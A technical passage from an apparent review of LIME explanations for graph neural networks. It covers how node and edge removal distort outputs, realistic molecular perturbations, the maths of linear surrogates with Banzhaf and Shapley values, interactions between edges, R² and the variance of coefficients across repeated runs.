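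The readout also affects a node's coefficient. Suppose, ignoring message passing, that five nodes have the final values 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Deleting a node of value 1 lowers the sum from 10 to 9 but raises the mean from 2 to 2.25, so the node would get a positive coefficient under a sum readout and a negative one under a mean readout. In general, deleting a node of value x from n nodes with mean m changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1), so every node below the average appears to count against the class. Setting the node's final value to zero instead changes the mean by −x/n, in this case from 2 to 1.8. The sign of the coefficient under a mean readout can therefore depend on whether the software deletes a node or blanks it out. With a sum readout the sign is the same either way, but the output can fall merely because the graph is smaller.

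Deleting edges leaves every node in place, even nodes with no edges left. In a GCN, the self-loop of a node with three neighbours has a weight of 1/4, which rises to 1 when the node loses all its edges. An atom that loses all its bonds therefore counts for more in its own vector. Some programs build the perturbed graph from only the surviving edges and drop isolated nodes, which again changes a mean readout. Scores that evaluate explanations by removing edges have the same weakness. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found that a common faithfulness score was inconsistent across removal strategies.

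Leaving the graph whole until the readout can avoid these effects. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* runs message passing on the intact molecule and leaves out the masked atoms only when the network adds up the atom vectors, so no degrees change and no bonds break. But by then the neighbours' vectors already contain information from the masked atoms, so the mask removes only part of the masked atoms' influence. The method also needs access to the network's internals.

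### Weaker messages and blank features

Weakening an edge, as in the version of LIME by Kasanishi and colleagues, can leave the weights of other edges unchanged, depending on the implementation. If the software multiplies a message after computing its GCN weight, the other weights don't change. If it writes the multiplier into the adjacency matrix, a node's degree becomes the sum of its edge weights. With one edge at 0.5, a node of degree 3 then has a degree of 2.5, and the weight of 0.289 in the earlier example rises to 0.309.

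Multipliers also shrink the total signal. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call this "Scale Drift". They measure the size of the messages in a layer by their mean squared length. If edge e has the multiplier ρₑ and carries a share ηₑ of the total, the size falls to at most

1 − Σₑ (1 − ρₑ²) ηₑ

of its original value. For the ring classifier's graph with 36 edges, a perfect explanation would keep the six ring edges and set the other thirty to 0. If all edges carry equal shares, only a sixth of the message size is left. The output may then change because the network receives a much weaker signal than usual, even though the right edges are intact. Luo and colleagues observed this with real networks: when they masked everything except the known correct edges, the network's internal vectors still moved away from those of the original graph. They also prove that the drift grows at least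 linearly with the number of layers, but they define the drift as a sum over layers, so it would grow even if every layer shrank by the same fraction. Their measurements are better evidence that the gap tends to persist or widen in deeper layers.

One remedy replaces a message m with √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε, where ε is a random vector of the same length as m. This destroys the message's content but preserves its squared length on average. In a task about counting rings in molecules, masking all but the correct edges reduced the original prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, whereas applying noise to the masked edges instead reduced it by 0.02. When randomly chosen edges were kept in place of the correct ones, the reductions were 0.59 with masking and 0.04 with noise.

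Luo and colleagues take the small losses as a sign that noise keeps the network in its normal range. But a surrogate learns from differences in output, and under noise the output changed little with the choice of which edges to keep intact. On a second ring task, the loss was 0.14 when the correct edges were kept and 0.13 when random ones were, compared with 0.36 and 0.48 under masking. Their complete method ranked the correct edges higher, on average over eight benchmarks, than the nine methods they compared it with, but it is not a version of LIME. It needs gradients and access to the messages, and by default it draws 16 noise samples for each estimate. In LIME, the noise would add another source of variation between runs.

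Fractional edge weights can cause errors even when the signal is not weak overall. For example, a network misclassified the graph in the previous section at edge weights of 0.9 and 0.3. Across all the weights tested in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, accuracy was high only when the weights of the motif edges and the other edges were both close to 1. Retraining a copy of the network on weighted graphs takes at most three rounds and little computing time, but it requires the training graphs and their labels, which someone explaining a black box may not have.

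Setting a node's features to zero leaves every edge unchanged, but zero is not a neutral value. Chemists often give each element its own column, so an atom's row has a single 1. A row of zeros then stands for an atom of no element, which never occurs in the training data. If the feature is electric charge, zero means an uncharged atom, so an atom that was already uncharged can never appear important. Substituting the average row is no better, since it might describe an atom that is 70% carbon and 20% oxygen. Copying another atom's row gives a real element, but possibly one that cannot form that many bonds.

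The choice of replacement value matters for images too. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple rules for filling in removed patches, including black and several kinds of average colour. For one picture of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. They explain that LIME works less well when the new colour resembles the old one or when the outline of a patch reveals what was there.

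### How soon a graph falls apart

The examples so far changed one component at a time, but LIME usually removes many at once. In a tree, a connected graph without rings, every edge is the only link between two parts, so a tree with 20 edges stays connected only if LIME deletes none of them. At a keep probability of 0.5, this has a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Each deleted edge adds one piece, so the average perturbed graph has 21 nodes in 11 pieces, about two nodes per piece. Even several rounds of message passing can spread little information within pieces this small.

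Other structures stay connected more often at the same keep probability. A ring of six edges stays connected in 11% of samples, although deleting even one edge means it is no longer a ring. A clique of six nodes, in which every pair shares an edge, stays connected in 81%. Raising p to 0.9 keeps the tree whole in 12% of samples, but it also affects what the surrogate can detect.

LIME's weighting does little to correct for this, since a graph that has lost half its edges still gets a weight of 0.50 under the default kernel for images. If p is 0.5, nearly all samples have lost about half their edges, so these fragments determine the coefficients.

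### Graphs unlike the training data

Training corrects a network's outputs only on graphs in the training set. If removing nodes and edges breaks a graph into disconnected fragments, the network still outputs a score, but its training included no such graphs, so the score may be unreliable.

In the ring classifier example from the first section, suppose the thirty other edges form branches that hang from the ring and contain no further rings. A second classifier, g, outputs 1 if the graph contains the ring and is connected, and 0 otherwise. The two classifiers agree on every connected graph, including all intact molecules, but their LIME explanations differ. For the original classifier, only the six ring edges matter. For g, deleting any branch edge also changes the output from 1 to 0, because it disconnects the graph, so all 36 edges get the same coefficient.

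It is debatable whether the explanation of g is wrong. The classifier does respond to every edge, and someone who wants to know how it behaves on arbitrary inputs should be told that. But the explanation is no help to a chemist who wants to know what distinguishes this molecule from others. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe the wider dispute as whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. They also note that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. For graphs, this means sampling edges independently even when two edges only ever appear together in real graphs.

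Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, showed the problem in a trained network. They built 2,000 graphs from random trees with either cycles or cliques attached and trained a five-layer GCN to tell the two kinds apart, which it did with 99% accuracy. They then tested occlusion, a method that removes parts of the graph and measures how much the output changes. They calculated the share of cycle or clique edges among the edges it ranked highest. For cliques, the share was 0.86, against 0.58 for random guessing. For cycles, it was 0.39, slightly below the 0.41 for guessing. In one of their example graphs, the edge that occlusion ranked highest was not part of a clique. Removing it disconnected the graph, and the network had seen only connected graphs in training.

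Disconnection may not fully explain the poor result on cycles. The network has only two classes, and a tree with a broken cycle belongs to neither. Such a graph is still much sparser than one with a clique, so the network may well keep predicting "cycle", which would make the cycle edges look unimportant. LIME with deletions relies on the same kind of altered graph as occlusion, usually with many more edges missing.

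In a molecule, a carbon atom normally forms four bonds, and other elements have their own limits, called valencies. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, write that most edge operations on a molecular graph violate these limits. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the network's internal vector for such a graph can lie far from those of the training graphs, which makes the prediction unreliable. How serious the violation is depends on whether the graph includes hydrogen atoms. Many datasets leave them out, so a carbon that has lost a single bond can be read as having an extra hydrogen. If the hydrogens are included as nodes, the carbon is one bond short.

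Atom features can also reveal a deleted bond. Many datasets store each atom's degree, its number of hydrogens and whether it belongs to an aromatic ring. Deleting a bond from the adjacency matrix leaves these features unchanged. A benzene ring with one bond missing still has six atoms marked as aromatic, so if a network relies on that mark, its prediction will hardly change. LIME would then give the ring bonds little importance, even though the ring is the reason for the prediction.

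### Realistic alternatives and their price

For molecules, one solution is to edit a text description instead of the graph. *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)* (2019) introduced a notation in which every string corresponds to a valid molecule. Wellawatte and colleagues insert, delete and replace symbols in these strings to generate molecules similar to the one being explained. By default they generate 3,000 strings with at most two changes each. The method needs no training and works with any classifier.

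Validity here means only that each atom has a permitted number of bonds. Some of the molecules have unusual rings or would be unstable, so Wellawatte and colleagues restricted the symbols to common elements and excluded most charged atoms. They found that after three changes most molecules were too different from the original to use, and after five almost none were similar to it. As an alternative, they searched PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds, for similar molecules. These are known to exist but were less similar to the original than the generated ones.

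Wellawatte and colleagues use the new molecules to find the smallest change that alters a prediction, not to fit a surrogate. LIME could not use them without a change to its components, because a string of zeros and ones can record which original bonds a molecule has kept, but not a nitrogen replacing a carbon or a new side chain. One way round this is to describe the molecules by chemical properties, such as the number of acid groups, and fit the linear model to those, so that the explanation lists properties instead of bonds. Wellawatte, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models*, review an approach of this kind and suggest chemical similarity as the measure of closeness. Altering the properties directly would bring back the original problem of impossible molecules. In their discussion of Shapley values, they warn against sampling impossible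 combinations, such as many acid groups but no hydrogen bond donors.

Replacing whole building blocks suits LIME's format better. In *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) split a molecule into a core and the groups attached to it, then replace the core or the groups with others from real compounds. A surrogate could use one digit per building block, with 1 for the original and 0 for a replacement, although they did not fit such a surrogate. The method requires a large reference collection. They extracted about 659,000 cores from 1.1 million compounds and allowed the number of atoms in a new core to differ from the original by at most 15%. The explanation is also coarser, since it cannot single out a bond within a block.

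Lamens and Bajorath also checked whether the altered molecules resembled the training data. The altered and test molecules had much the same distribution of similarities to the training molecules, and the classifiers, which were random forests rather than GNNs, predicted both with about equal confidence. The similarity check would work for any version of LIME, but confidence is less informative for a neural network, which can make very confident predictions on graphs unlike its training data.

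Outside chemistry, there are usually no set rules for what makes a graph valid, so a method has to learn from examples. *D4Explainer* (2023) trains a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into graphs that resemble the training set. It can add edges as well as remove them, but it must be trained on a set of graphs before it can explain anything. Instead of generating graphs, Faber and colleagues compare the graph being explained with the ten most similar graphs of its own class and the ten most similar of the other class, and look for nodes that set it apart from the other class. In their test, this method scored 0.78 on cycles and 0.99 on cliques. It requires the training graphs and the network's node vectors, so it can't treat the classifier as a black box.

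### Realism and rerun stability

More realistic samples do not necessarily make LIME's explanations more repeatable. Lindl and colleagues tested this on images, where generative models can fill in a removed patch to match its surroundings (inpainting). They compared ordinary LIME, which fills each removed patch with its average colour, with two versions that use inpainting. LIME-G uses an older model, DeepFill, and their own version, LILI, uses a newer one, LaMa. They explained each of 100 images ten times with the same patches but different random samples. They then measured how well the ten runs agreed on the order of the top ten patches, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

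| Method | Distance from real images (lower is more realistic) | Kendall's W | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | 9.0 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | 12.4 |

LIME-G is a poor test of realism, because its images were further from real ones than those with plain patches. LILI's images were by far the most realistic, yet its runs agreed with each other slightly less than LIME's did. The gap of 0.037 is small compared with the standard deviations across images, which were 0.080 for LIME and 0.109 for LILI. LILI did somewhat better on a test of whether the classifier still recognises an image cropped to the highlighted region, but it took nearly three times as long per explanation.

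Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower agreement. Ordinary LIME always replaces a given patch with the same colour, whereas the inpainted content depends on which other patches are missing. LILI also enlarges the removed areas by a few pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap. The second reason is specific to images, but the first would also apply to a generator that fills gaps in a graph, since each replacement would depend on the rest of the sample. A linear surrogate cannot represent this dependence because it has only one coefficient per component.

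LaMa sometimes rebuilt the objects that had been removed, so the removed areas were enlarged. In one image, it rebuilt three rose hips from traces at the edge of the gap, and the classifier remained confident. When the gap was widened by eight pixels on each side, the rose hips disappeared and the confidence fell sharply. A generator trained on molecules could make the same mistake with a benzene ring. Given five of the six bonds, it would probably restore the missing one, and LIME would then record that removing the bond had no effect.

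## What a linear surrogate can and cannot express

With unlimited samples, all runs of LIME on the same graph would agree, and any remaining fault would come from the linear surrogate or the settings. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the sample grows, and derived a formula for them. They studied images, but their results require only random strings of zeros and ones and a bounded output, so they also apply to graphs whose edges LIME switches on and off.

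### The coefficient with unlimited samples

Suppose LIME keeps each component independently with probability p, gives every perturbed graph the same weight and uses no penalty. Because the components are independent, the least-squares coefficient of component j depends only on how the output f varies with zⱼ:

wⱼ = Cov(f, zⱼ) / Var(zⱼ)

Let M₁ be the mean output over graphs that contain component j, and M₀ the mean over graphs that lack it. The overall mean is pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀, so

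Cov(f, zⱼ) = pM₁ − p(pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀) = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)

The variance of zⱼ is p(1 − p). Dividing by it leaves

wⱼ = M₁ − M₀

The coefficient is therefore the mean output with the component present minus the mean output with it absent. Both means are taken over graphs in which the other components are randomly kept or removed. If p is 0.5, the coefficient describes the effect of an edge in graphs that have lost about half their other edges, which may differ greatly from its effect in the intact graph.

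The kernel changes these averages. Under the Euclidean kernel, each missing component multiplies a graph's weight by e^(−1/σ²), so weighting the graphs has the same effect as sampling them with a higher keep probability:

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) e^(−1/σ²))

At p = 0.5, p′ is 0.73 when σ = 1 and within about one ten-millionth of 1 when σ = 0.25. The cosine kernel does not reduce to a new p in this way, and *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that LIME's usual exponential kernel is hard to characterise analytically. For a graph with 36 edges, however, the default cosine kernel raises the average share of edges kept from 0.50 to only 0.52.

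None of this matters if the components' effects are additive, because M₁ − M₀ is then the same at every p. Garreau and Mardaoui also found no dependence on the kernel width for linear models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to its gradient, but also that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

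### Six necessary edges

The ring classifier outputs 1 only if all six ring edges are present. When a given ring edge is present, the output is 1 with probability p⁵, the chance that the other five also survive. When it is absent, the output is 0, so each ring edge gets the coefficient p⁵. For any of the other thirty edges, the mean output is p⁶ whether the edge is present or not, so the coefficient is 0.

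The local fit follows from the same quantities. Each ring edge accounts for a variance of p(1 − p) · p¹⁰, and the total variance of the output is p⁶(1 − p⁶), which gives

R² = 6p⁵(1 − p) / (1 − p⁶)

| Keep probability | Coefficient of each ring edge | R² | Surrogate's output for the intact graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

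The ranking is correct in every row, with six equal coefficients at the top and thirty zeros below. But the size of the coefficients differs by a factor of 19 between the first row and the last, although the classifier and the graph are the same. Someone who ignores coefficients below 0.1 would discard the whole ring at p = 0.5. The surrogate's output is also far from the classifier's true output of 1 on the graph it is meant to explain.

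Garreau and Mardaoui found the same pattern in images. If a shape spreads over k patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(k−1), and their test runs with 1,000 samples matched this prediction. For six patches, this approximation gives 1/32, or 0.031, while their exact formula with the default cosine kernel gives 0.038 for the ring edges.

### Two edges of which either is enough

Now suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two particular edges is present. The output is always 1 when the first edge is present, and when it is absent, the output is 1 only if the second edge was kept, which has probability p. Each edge therefore gets the coefficient 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.1 at p = 0.9. Over the same range, R² is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) and falls from 0.67 to 0.18.

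Raising p thus makes necessary edges look more important and redundant edges less important, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose a classifier's output is the average of the outputs of the ring classifier and an either-or classifier for edges 7 and 8. The LIME explanation of a sum is the sum of the separate explanations, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out, so each edge's coefficient is half its value in the separate explanation. At p = 0.5, edges 7 and 8 get 0.25 each and the ring edges get 0.016 each. At p = 0.9, the ring edges get 0.295 each and edges 7 and 8 get only 0.05 each. The order switches at a keep probability of about 0.755, where p⁵ equals 1 − p.

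Both rankings are correct, but they measure different effects, and few users choose p with either effect in mind. As p approaches 1, LIME measures the effect of removing a single edge from the intact graph, so redundant edges get zero weight. As p approaches 0, it measures the effect of a single edge on its own, and the edges of a ring get zero weight instead.

Amoukou and Brunel raise the related objection that LIME can credit features that the model does not use for the input in question, even with exact computation and independent features. In their example, the sign of one feature determines which of two other pairs of features the model uses. Similarly, a graph classifier might output z₂ if edge 1 is present and z₃ if it is absent. Edge 1 is present in the original graph, so the output there depends on edge 2 alone. LIME gives edge 2 the coefficient p and edge 3 the coefficient 1 − p,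 so the two are equal at p = 0.5. Edge 3 does matter in perturbed graphs without edge 1, so how much credit it deserves depends on how far from the original graph the explanation should apply.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists solved this regression before LIME existed. They wanted a fair measure of how much each player contributes to a group. A player who joins or stays out corresponds to a component that LIME keeps or removes. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) models players as joining independently with given probabilities and fits the best linear approximation to the group's payoff. Marichal and Mathonet proved that a player's coefficient is the expected change in payoff when that player joins. When every player joins with probability p = 0.5, this is the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power.

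The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, is the average of the same coefficient over all keep probabilities p from 0 to 1. This average is 1/6 for a ring edge, whose coefficient is p⁵, and 1/2 for one of two interchangeable edges, whose coefficient is 1 − p. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two values in the same way and adds that other distributions over p produce other members of the family.

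Changing LIME's weighting kernel can turn its linear fit into several known explanation methods. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that an unpenalized fit over all possible subsets of components gives Banzhaf values if the subsets are weighted equally, and Shapley values under a particular kernel. If the kernel gives weight only to the intact input and the inputs missing one component, the fit gives the effect of deleting each component alone.

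Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the difference between the output for the full graph and the output with every component removed, which is 1 in both examples. LIME's coefficients for the ring add up to 0.19 at p = 0.5 and 3.54 at p = 0.9, so they should not be read as shares of the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* considers Shapley values the most complete of these summaries because they add up this way, but grants that the best choice may depend on the use. A drawback for graph classifiers is that Shapley values average over all values of p, including small ones, where almost nothing of the graph is left and the network's output is least trustworthy. Averaging also hides the difference between necessary and redundant edges, which coefficients at two values of p would show.

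### Where interactions come from in a trained network

Edges interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Message passing produces such interactions by itself. In the chain a–b–c with features 1, 2 and 4, one round of adding up neighbours gave outputs that a linear surrogate matched exactly. With two rounds, the outputs are 7 with no edges, 16 with only a–b, 25 with only b–c and 39 with both. Adding the separate effects of 9 and 18 to the baseline of 7 gives only 34. The remaining 5 comes from a and c receiving each other's features, 4 and 1, which requires both edges.

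*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for graph convolutional networks with ReLU activations, which set negative numbers to zero. Such a network is locally linear in its node features if the edges stay fixed, but with more than one convolution layer it is not locally linear in its edges. The departure from linearity can still be small. In the two-round chain, a linear surrogate fitted to all four outputs has an R² of 0.99.

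Converting the network's raw scores into probabilities adds more interactions. If the raw score starts at −4 and two edges each add 3, the probability is 0.02 with neither edge, 0.27 with one and 0.88 with both. The first edge therefore raises the probability by 0.25 and the second by 0.61, although both add the same amount to the raw score. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, explain raw scores for this reason, and LIME can do the same if the scores are available.

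Their results also show that the ring classifier is plausible. They trained networks to recognise benzene rings, masked atoms by replacing their features with the graph's average, and computed the exact contribution of every group of atoms. In a benzene molecule with 21 atoms, the six ring atoms acting together made the largest positive contribution. In a molecule that another network correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions along the bonds of the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms by themselves.

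Interactions can also be negative. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77%, and uncovering the second raised it by 4 percentage points. The two patches largely duplicated each other's evidence, which a sum of two scores cannot express.

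### Larger components

One remedy is to keep the linear surrogate but switch groups of edges, called components, on and off together. If all six ring edges form a single component, that component gets a coefficient of 1, every other component gets 0, and R² is 1 at any keep probability. The explanation is also shorter. However, it is difficult to choose components that match what the classifier uses. If five ring edges lie in one component and the sixth shares another with four irrelevant edges, both components get the coefficient p, and the irrelevant edges receive as much credit as the ring edges. Garreau and Mardaoui observed this in images, where a patch that contains only a small part of the shape gets the same coefficient as the patch that contains the rest.

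When two components are merged, the Banzhaf value of the new component is the sum of the old values. For example, two ring edges with values of 1/32 each become one component with a value of 1/16. Coefficients add up this way only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, the merged component gets 0.66, while the separate coefficients add up to 1.18. Explanations that use different components are therefore hard to compare for most values of p.

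Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, build larger components automatically. Their motivating example is the nitro group, which contributes more as a whole than its edges do separately. Their method, SeeExplainer, takes the roughly √n nodes with the most neighbours in a graph of n nodes as centres and assigns every other node to one of them. It then keeps splitting groups in two as long as the edge-to-node ratios of the two parts add up to more than the ratio of the whole group. Finally, it deletes each group and each edge between groups in turn, and reports those whose deletion lowers the output by more than deleting a single edge does on average.

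This grouping does not depend on the classifier, and its splitting rule tends to break up rings. A six-atom ring has six edges and six nodes, an edge-to-node ratio of 1. Dividing it into two three-atom chains gives two ratios of 2/3, which add up to 4/3, so the method splits the ring. SeeExplainer would still find the ring edges in the ring classifier, because deleting either chain or either edge connecting them changes the output. It would miss two interchangeable groups, because the prediction holds when only one of them is deleted.

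Chen and colleagues score an explanation by how much the output falls when the explanation is removed, minus how much it falls when only the explanation is kept. On MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules, SeeExplainer scored 64 with one type of network. Explanations made only of groups scored 16, and those made only of connecting edges scored 12. The full explanation beat the sum of the two parts in 11 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, which they take as evidence of joint effects. However, the full explanation also contains more of the graph than either part, and the test does not separate the benefit of size from that of grouping.

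### Terms for pairs of edges

Another option is to keep single edges as components and give the surrogate extra terms:

w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ + Σⱼₖ wⱼₖ zⱼ zₖ

where the last sum runs over pairs of edges. For the either-or classifier, the exact formula is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. The negative last term means that the edges can replace each other. For the earlier chain whose classifier outputs 1 if node b has an even number of edges, it is 1 − z₁ − z₂ + 2z₁z₂. The linear surrogate gave both of those edges 0, and one extra term solves the problem completely.

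A surrogate needs more than pairwise terms to represent the ring. Marichal and Mathonet derive a formula for R² when the surrogate has terms for groups of up to k components. For the ring, their formula makes R² equal to the share of perturbed graphs that have lost at most k ring edges, counting only graphs that have lost at least one.

| Largest group with its own term | Coefficients for 36 edges | R² at p = 0.5 | R² at p = 0.9 |
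|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 37 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Two edges | 667 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Three edges | 7,807 | 0.65 | 0.997 |
| Six edges | 2,391,496 | 1 | 1 |

LIME cannot determine 7,807 coefficients from 5,000 samples without a penalty or some other restriction. Allowing only pairs of edges that share a node would sharply reduce the number of coefficients, but only six of the 15 pairs in the ring share a node, and R² at p = 0.5 would reach only 0.19.

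Adding terms to the surrogate also changes the meaning of the existing ones. When the surrogate for the ring includes all pairs of edges, the coefficient of each single ring edge changes from p⁵ to −4p⁵, or −0.125 at p = 0.5. A reader who looked only at the single-edge coefficients would think that the ring counts against the class. Replacing zⱼ with zⱼ − p in every term keeps these coefficients at p⁵.

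Users who want to know only whether an edge interacts with others can run the linear version at two values of the keep probability p. By Marichal and Mathonet's formulas, the rate at which an edge's coefficient rises with p equals the sum of its pairwise interactions. If the coefficient rises, the edge mostly depends on partners, and if it falls, the edge mostly has substitutes. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so an edge with a constant coefficient may still interact with others. For users who already suspect a particular group of edges, *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) extends the least-squares approach to the influence of a whole group. Adding all six ring edges at once raises the output from 0 to 1 at every value of p.

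Knowledge of the network can make larger interactions practical to compute. GraphSHAP-IQ, the method of Muschalik and colleagues, uses the fact that if the readout and the output layer are linear, atoms too far apart to influence a common node cannot interact. For a molecule with 30 atoms, it needed 7,693 runs of the network instead of about a billion. It is exact, but it requires a suitable architecture and a known number of layers, whereas LIME can be used without knowing how the classifier works. With a nonlinear readout, Muschalik and colleagues found interactions between atoms that far apart, which GraphSHAP-IQ would have left out.

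### Trees, kernels and polynomials

A regression tree predicts the output through a series of tests, such as whether edge 3 is present. It can represent the ring classifier exactly with six tests in a row, giving 1 if all six pass and 0 otherwise. Sokol and Flach use trees that cover several classes at once, and they guarantee a perfect match with the classifier under certain conditions. A tree can also show things that coefficients can't, such as which edge to remove to change the prediction.

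Trees are easy to read, but they impose an order that the classifier may not have. The six ring edges are interchangeable, yet a tree must split on one of them first. A common importance score for trees adds up how much the splits on each edge reduce the variance. At p = 0.5, the first ring edge gets 1/63 of the total and the share doubles with each later edge, so the last gets 32/63. These scores are badly wrong even though the tree fits perfectly. Ordinary tree learners also choose splits one at a time. For the chain with the even-number rule, neither edge reduces the variance by itself, so a learner that requires some improvement from every split would stop before making one.

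Bouyahia and Kalogeratos try to address the weaknesses of this greedy search with neural decision trees. They fit an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples and translate it into a small neural network, in which each question becomes a neuron in the first layer and each leaf a neuron in the second. Smooth transitions replace the hard yes-or-no thresholds, and all the questions are adjusted together to match the classifier better. They report a consistently better local fit than the usual surrogates on several tabular datasets, though the method takes more computation.

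Bouyahia and Kalogeratos did not test graphs, where the gain may be smaller. Smooth thresholds help when a feature such as age varies continuously, but an edge is either present or absent, and a hard threshold already separates those two cases. The main potential benefit is the joint adjustment, although it starts from the greedy tree and inherits its structure. For the ring, the translated network could have up to 279 adjustable numbers, compared with 37 in the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that users can still trace a path from the root to a leaf. But once the transitions are smooth, a prediction can blend several leaves, and a single path only approximates it.

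Kernel methods vary more in what they can express. The HSIC Lasso in StructuralGraphLIME has no terms for joint effects, but a kernel that compares whole strings of zeros and ones could fit any interaction, given enough samples. Its prediction would be a weighted sum over hundreds or thousands of perturbed graphs, with no coefficient for any edge, so the user would need a second method to explain the surrogate.

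Wang and colleagues base their surrogate on message passing. It is a polynomial in the adjacency matrix, whose powers count the paths of a given length between two nodes, with one set of weights for each length up to the number of layers. For a network with three layers and ten features per node, the surrogate needs 30 weights, however many edges the graph has. In tests on node classification, it was up to three orders of magnitude better than earlier methods by their own measure of faithfulness. However, the explanation still reduces the polynomial to one gradient per edge, which loses the interactions between edges.

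### What R² does and doesn't reveal

If every coefficient is near 0, the classifier may be ignoring the edges, or it may be using them in combinations that a linear model cannot represent. The outputs hardly vary in the first case, while in the second they vary a great deal and R² is low. An explanation should therefore include both R² and the spread of the outputs. R² alone is not enough, because it is undefined when the output is constant and can be low when the surrogate misses only tiny fluctuations.

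A low R² does not prove that the ranking is wrong. At p = 0.5, the ring edges are ranked exactly where they should be, although R² is only 0.10. A higher R² at another p does not indicate a better explanation either. Raising p improves the fit for the ring and worsens it for the two interchangeable edges, so a user who picks the p with the highest R² is also picking which kind of edge will stand out.

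A high R² can be more misleading. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.5 if all six ring edges are present, plus 0.5 if edge 7 is present. At p = 0.5, the surrogate gives edge 7 a coefficient of 0.5 and each ring edge 0.016, with an R² of 0.95. Yet removing any ring edge from the intact graph cuts the output from 1 to 0.5, just as removing edge 7 does. The ring survives in only one of 64 perturbed graphs, so it contributes little to the variance, and failing to capture its effect barely lowers R². The error is visible at the original graph, where the surrogate outputs 0.55 and the classifier outputs 1.

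R² also rises with the number of coefficients, even when the added terms are unrelated to the classifier's output. When a surrogate with k coefficients besides the intercept is fitted to n equally weighted graphs whose outputs are noise, the expected R² is k/(n − 1). For 36 edges and 200 perturbed graphs, that is 0.18, more than the true value for the ring at p = 0.5. For a surrogate with all pairs of edges and 5,000 graphs, it is 0.13. A fair comparison between a linear surrogate and a tree or neural decision tree therefore requires perturbed graphs that neither was fitted to. Even then, R² measures agreement with the classifier on those graphs, many of which may be fragments unlike anything in its training data.

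A useful report of a LIME explanation would include R² on fresh graphs, the spread of the outputs, the keep probability, the kernel width, and the surrogate's output for the original graph next to the classifier's. This takes some extra runs of the classifier, but it would have shown the problem with the ring at p = 0.5, where the surrogate returns 0.11 for a graph that the classifier scores as 1.

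## Why repeated runs give different explanations

LIME's coefficients approach the values in the previous section as the number of samples grows. A single run uses perhaps 1,000 or 5,000 perturbed graphs, and repeated runs give different coefficients because each seed draws different graphs. How much the coefficients differ depends on the number of samples, how well a linear model fits the classifier, the kernel and the penalty.

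### The standard error of a coefficient

A coefficient is the mean output with an edge present minus the mean output with it absent. For the ring classifier with p = 0.5 and 1,000 equally weighted samples, about 500 samples contain a given ring edge, and each of those has an output of 1 with probability 1/32. The variance is 1/32 × 31/32, or 0.030, so the mean of these outputs has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(0.030/500), or 0.0078. The other 500 samples add no error because their output is always 0.

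LIME fits all the edges together, so variation that the other five ring edges explain no longer counts as noise. For equally weighted samples, the standard error of a coefficient is approximately

√(V(1 − R²) / (n p(1 − p)))

where V is the variance of the outputs. For the ring, V is 1/64 × 63/64, or 0.0154, and R² is 0.095, which gives 0.0075 with 1,000 samples. The true coefficient of a ring edge is 0.031, about four times as large. The thirty irrelevant edges have the same standard error around a true coefficient of 0.

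| Samples | Graphs with an intact ring, on average | Standard error | Ring coefficient divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.024 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 2.3 | 0.019 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.0075 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 78 | 0.0033 | 9.4 |

The standard errors in the first two rows are too low, because fitting 37 coefficients uses up many of the degrees of freedom in such a small sample. With 100 samples, the standard error is closer to 0.03, about the size of the ring coefficient. Samples this small are used in practice; Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL-AI, uses 150 by default.

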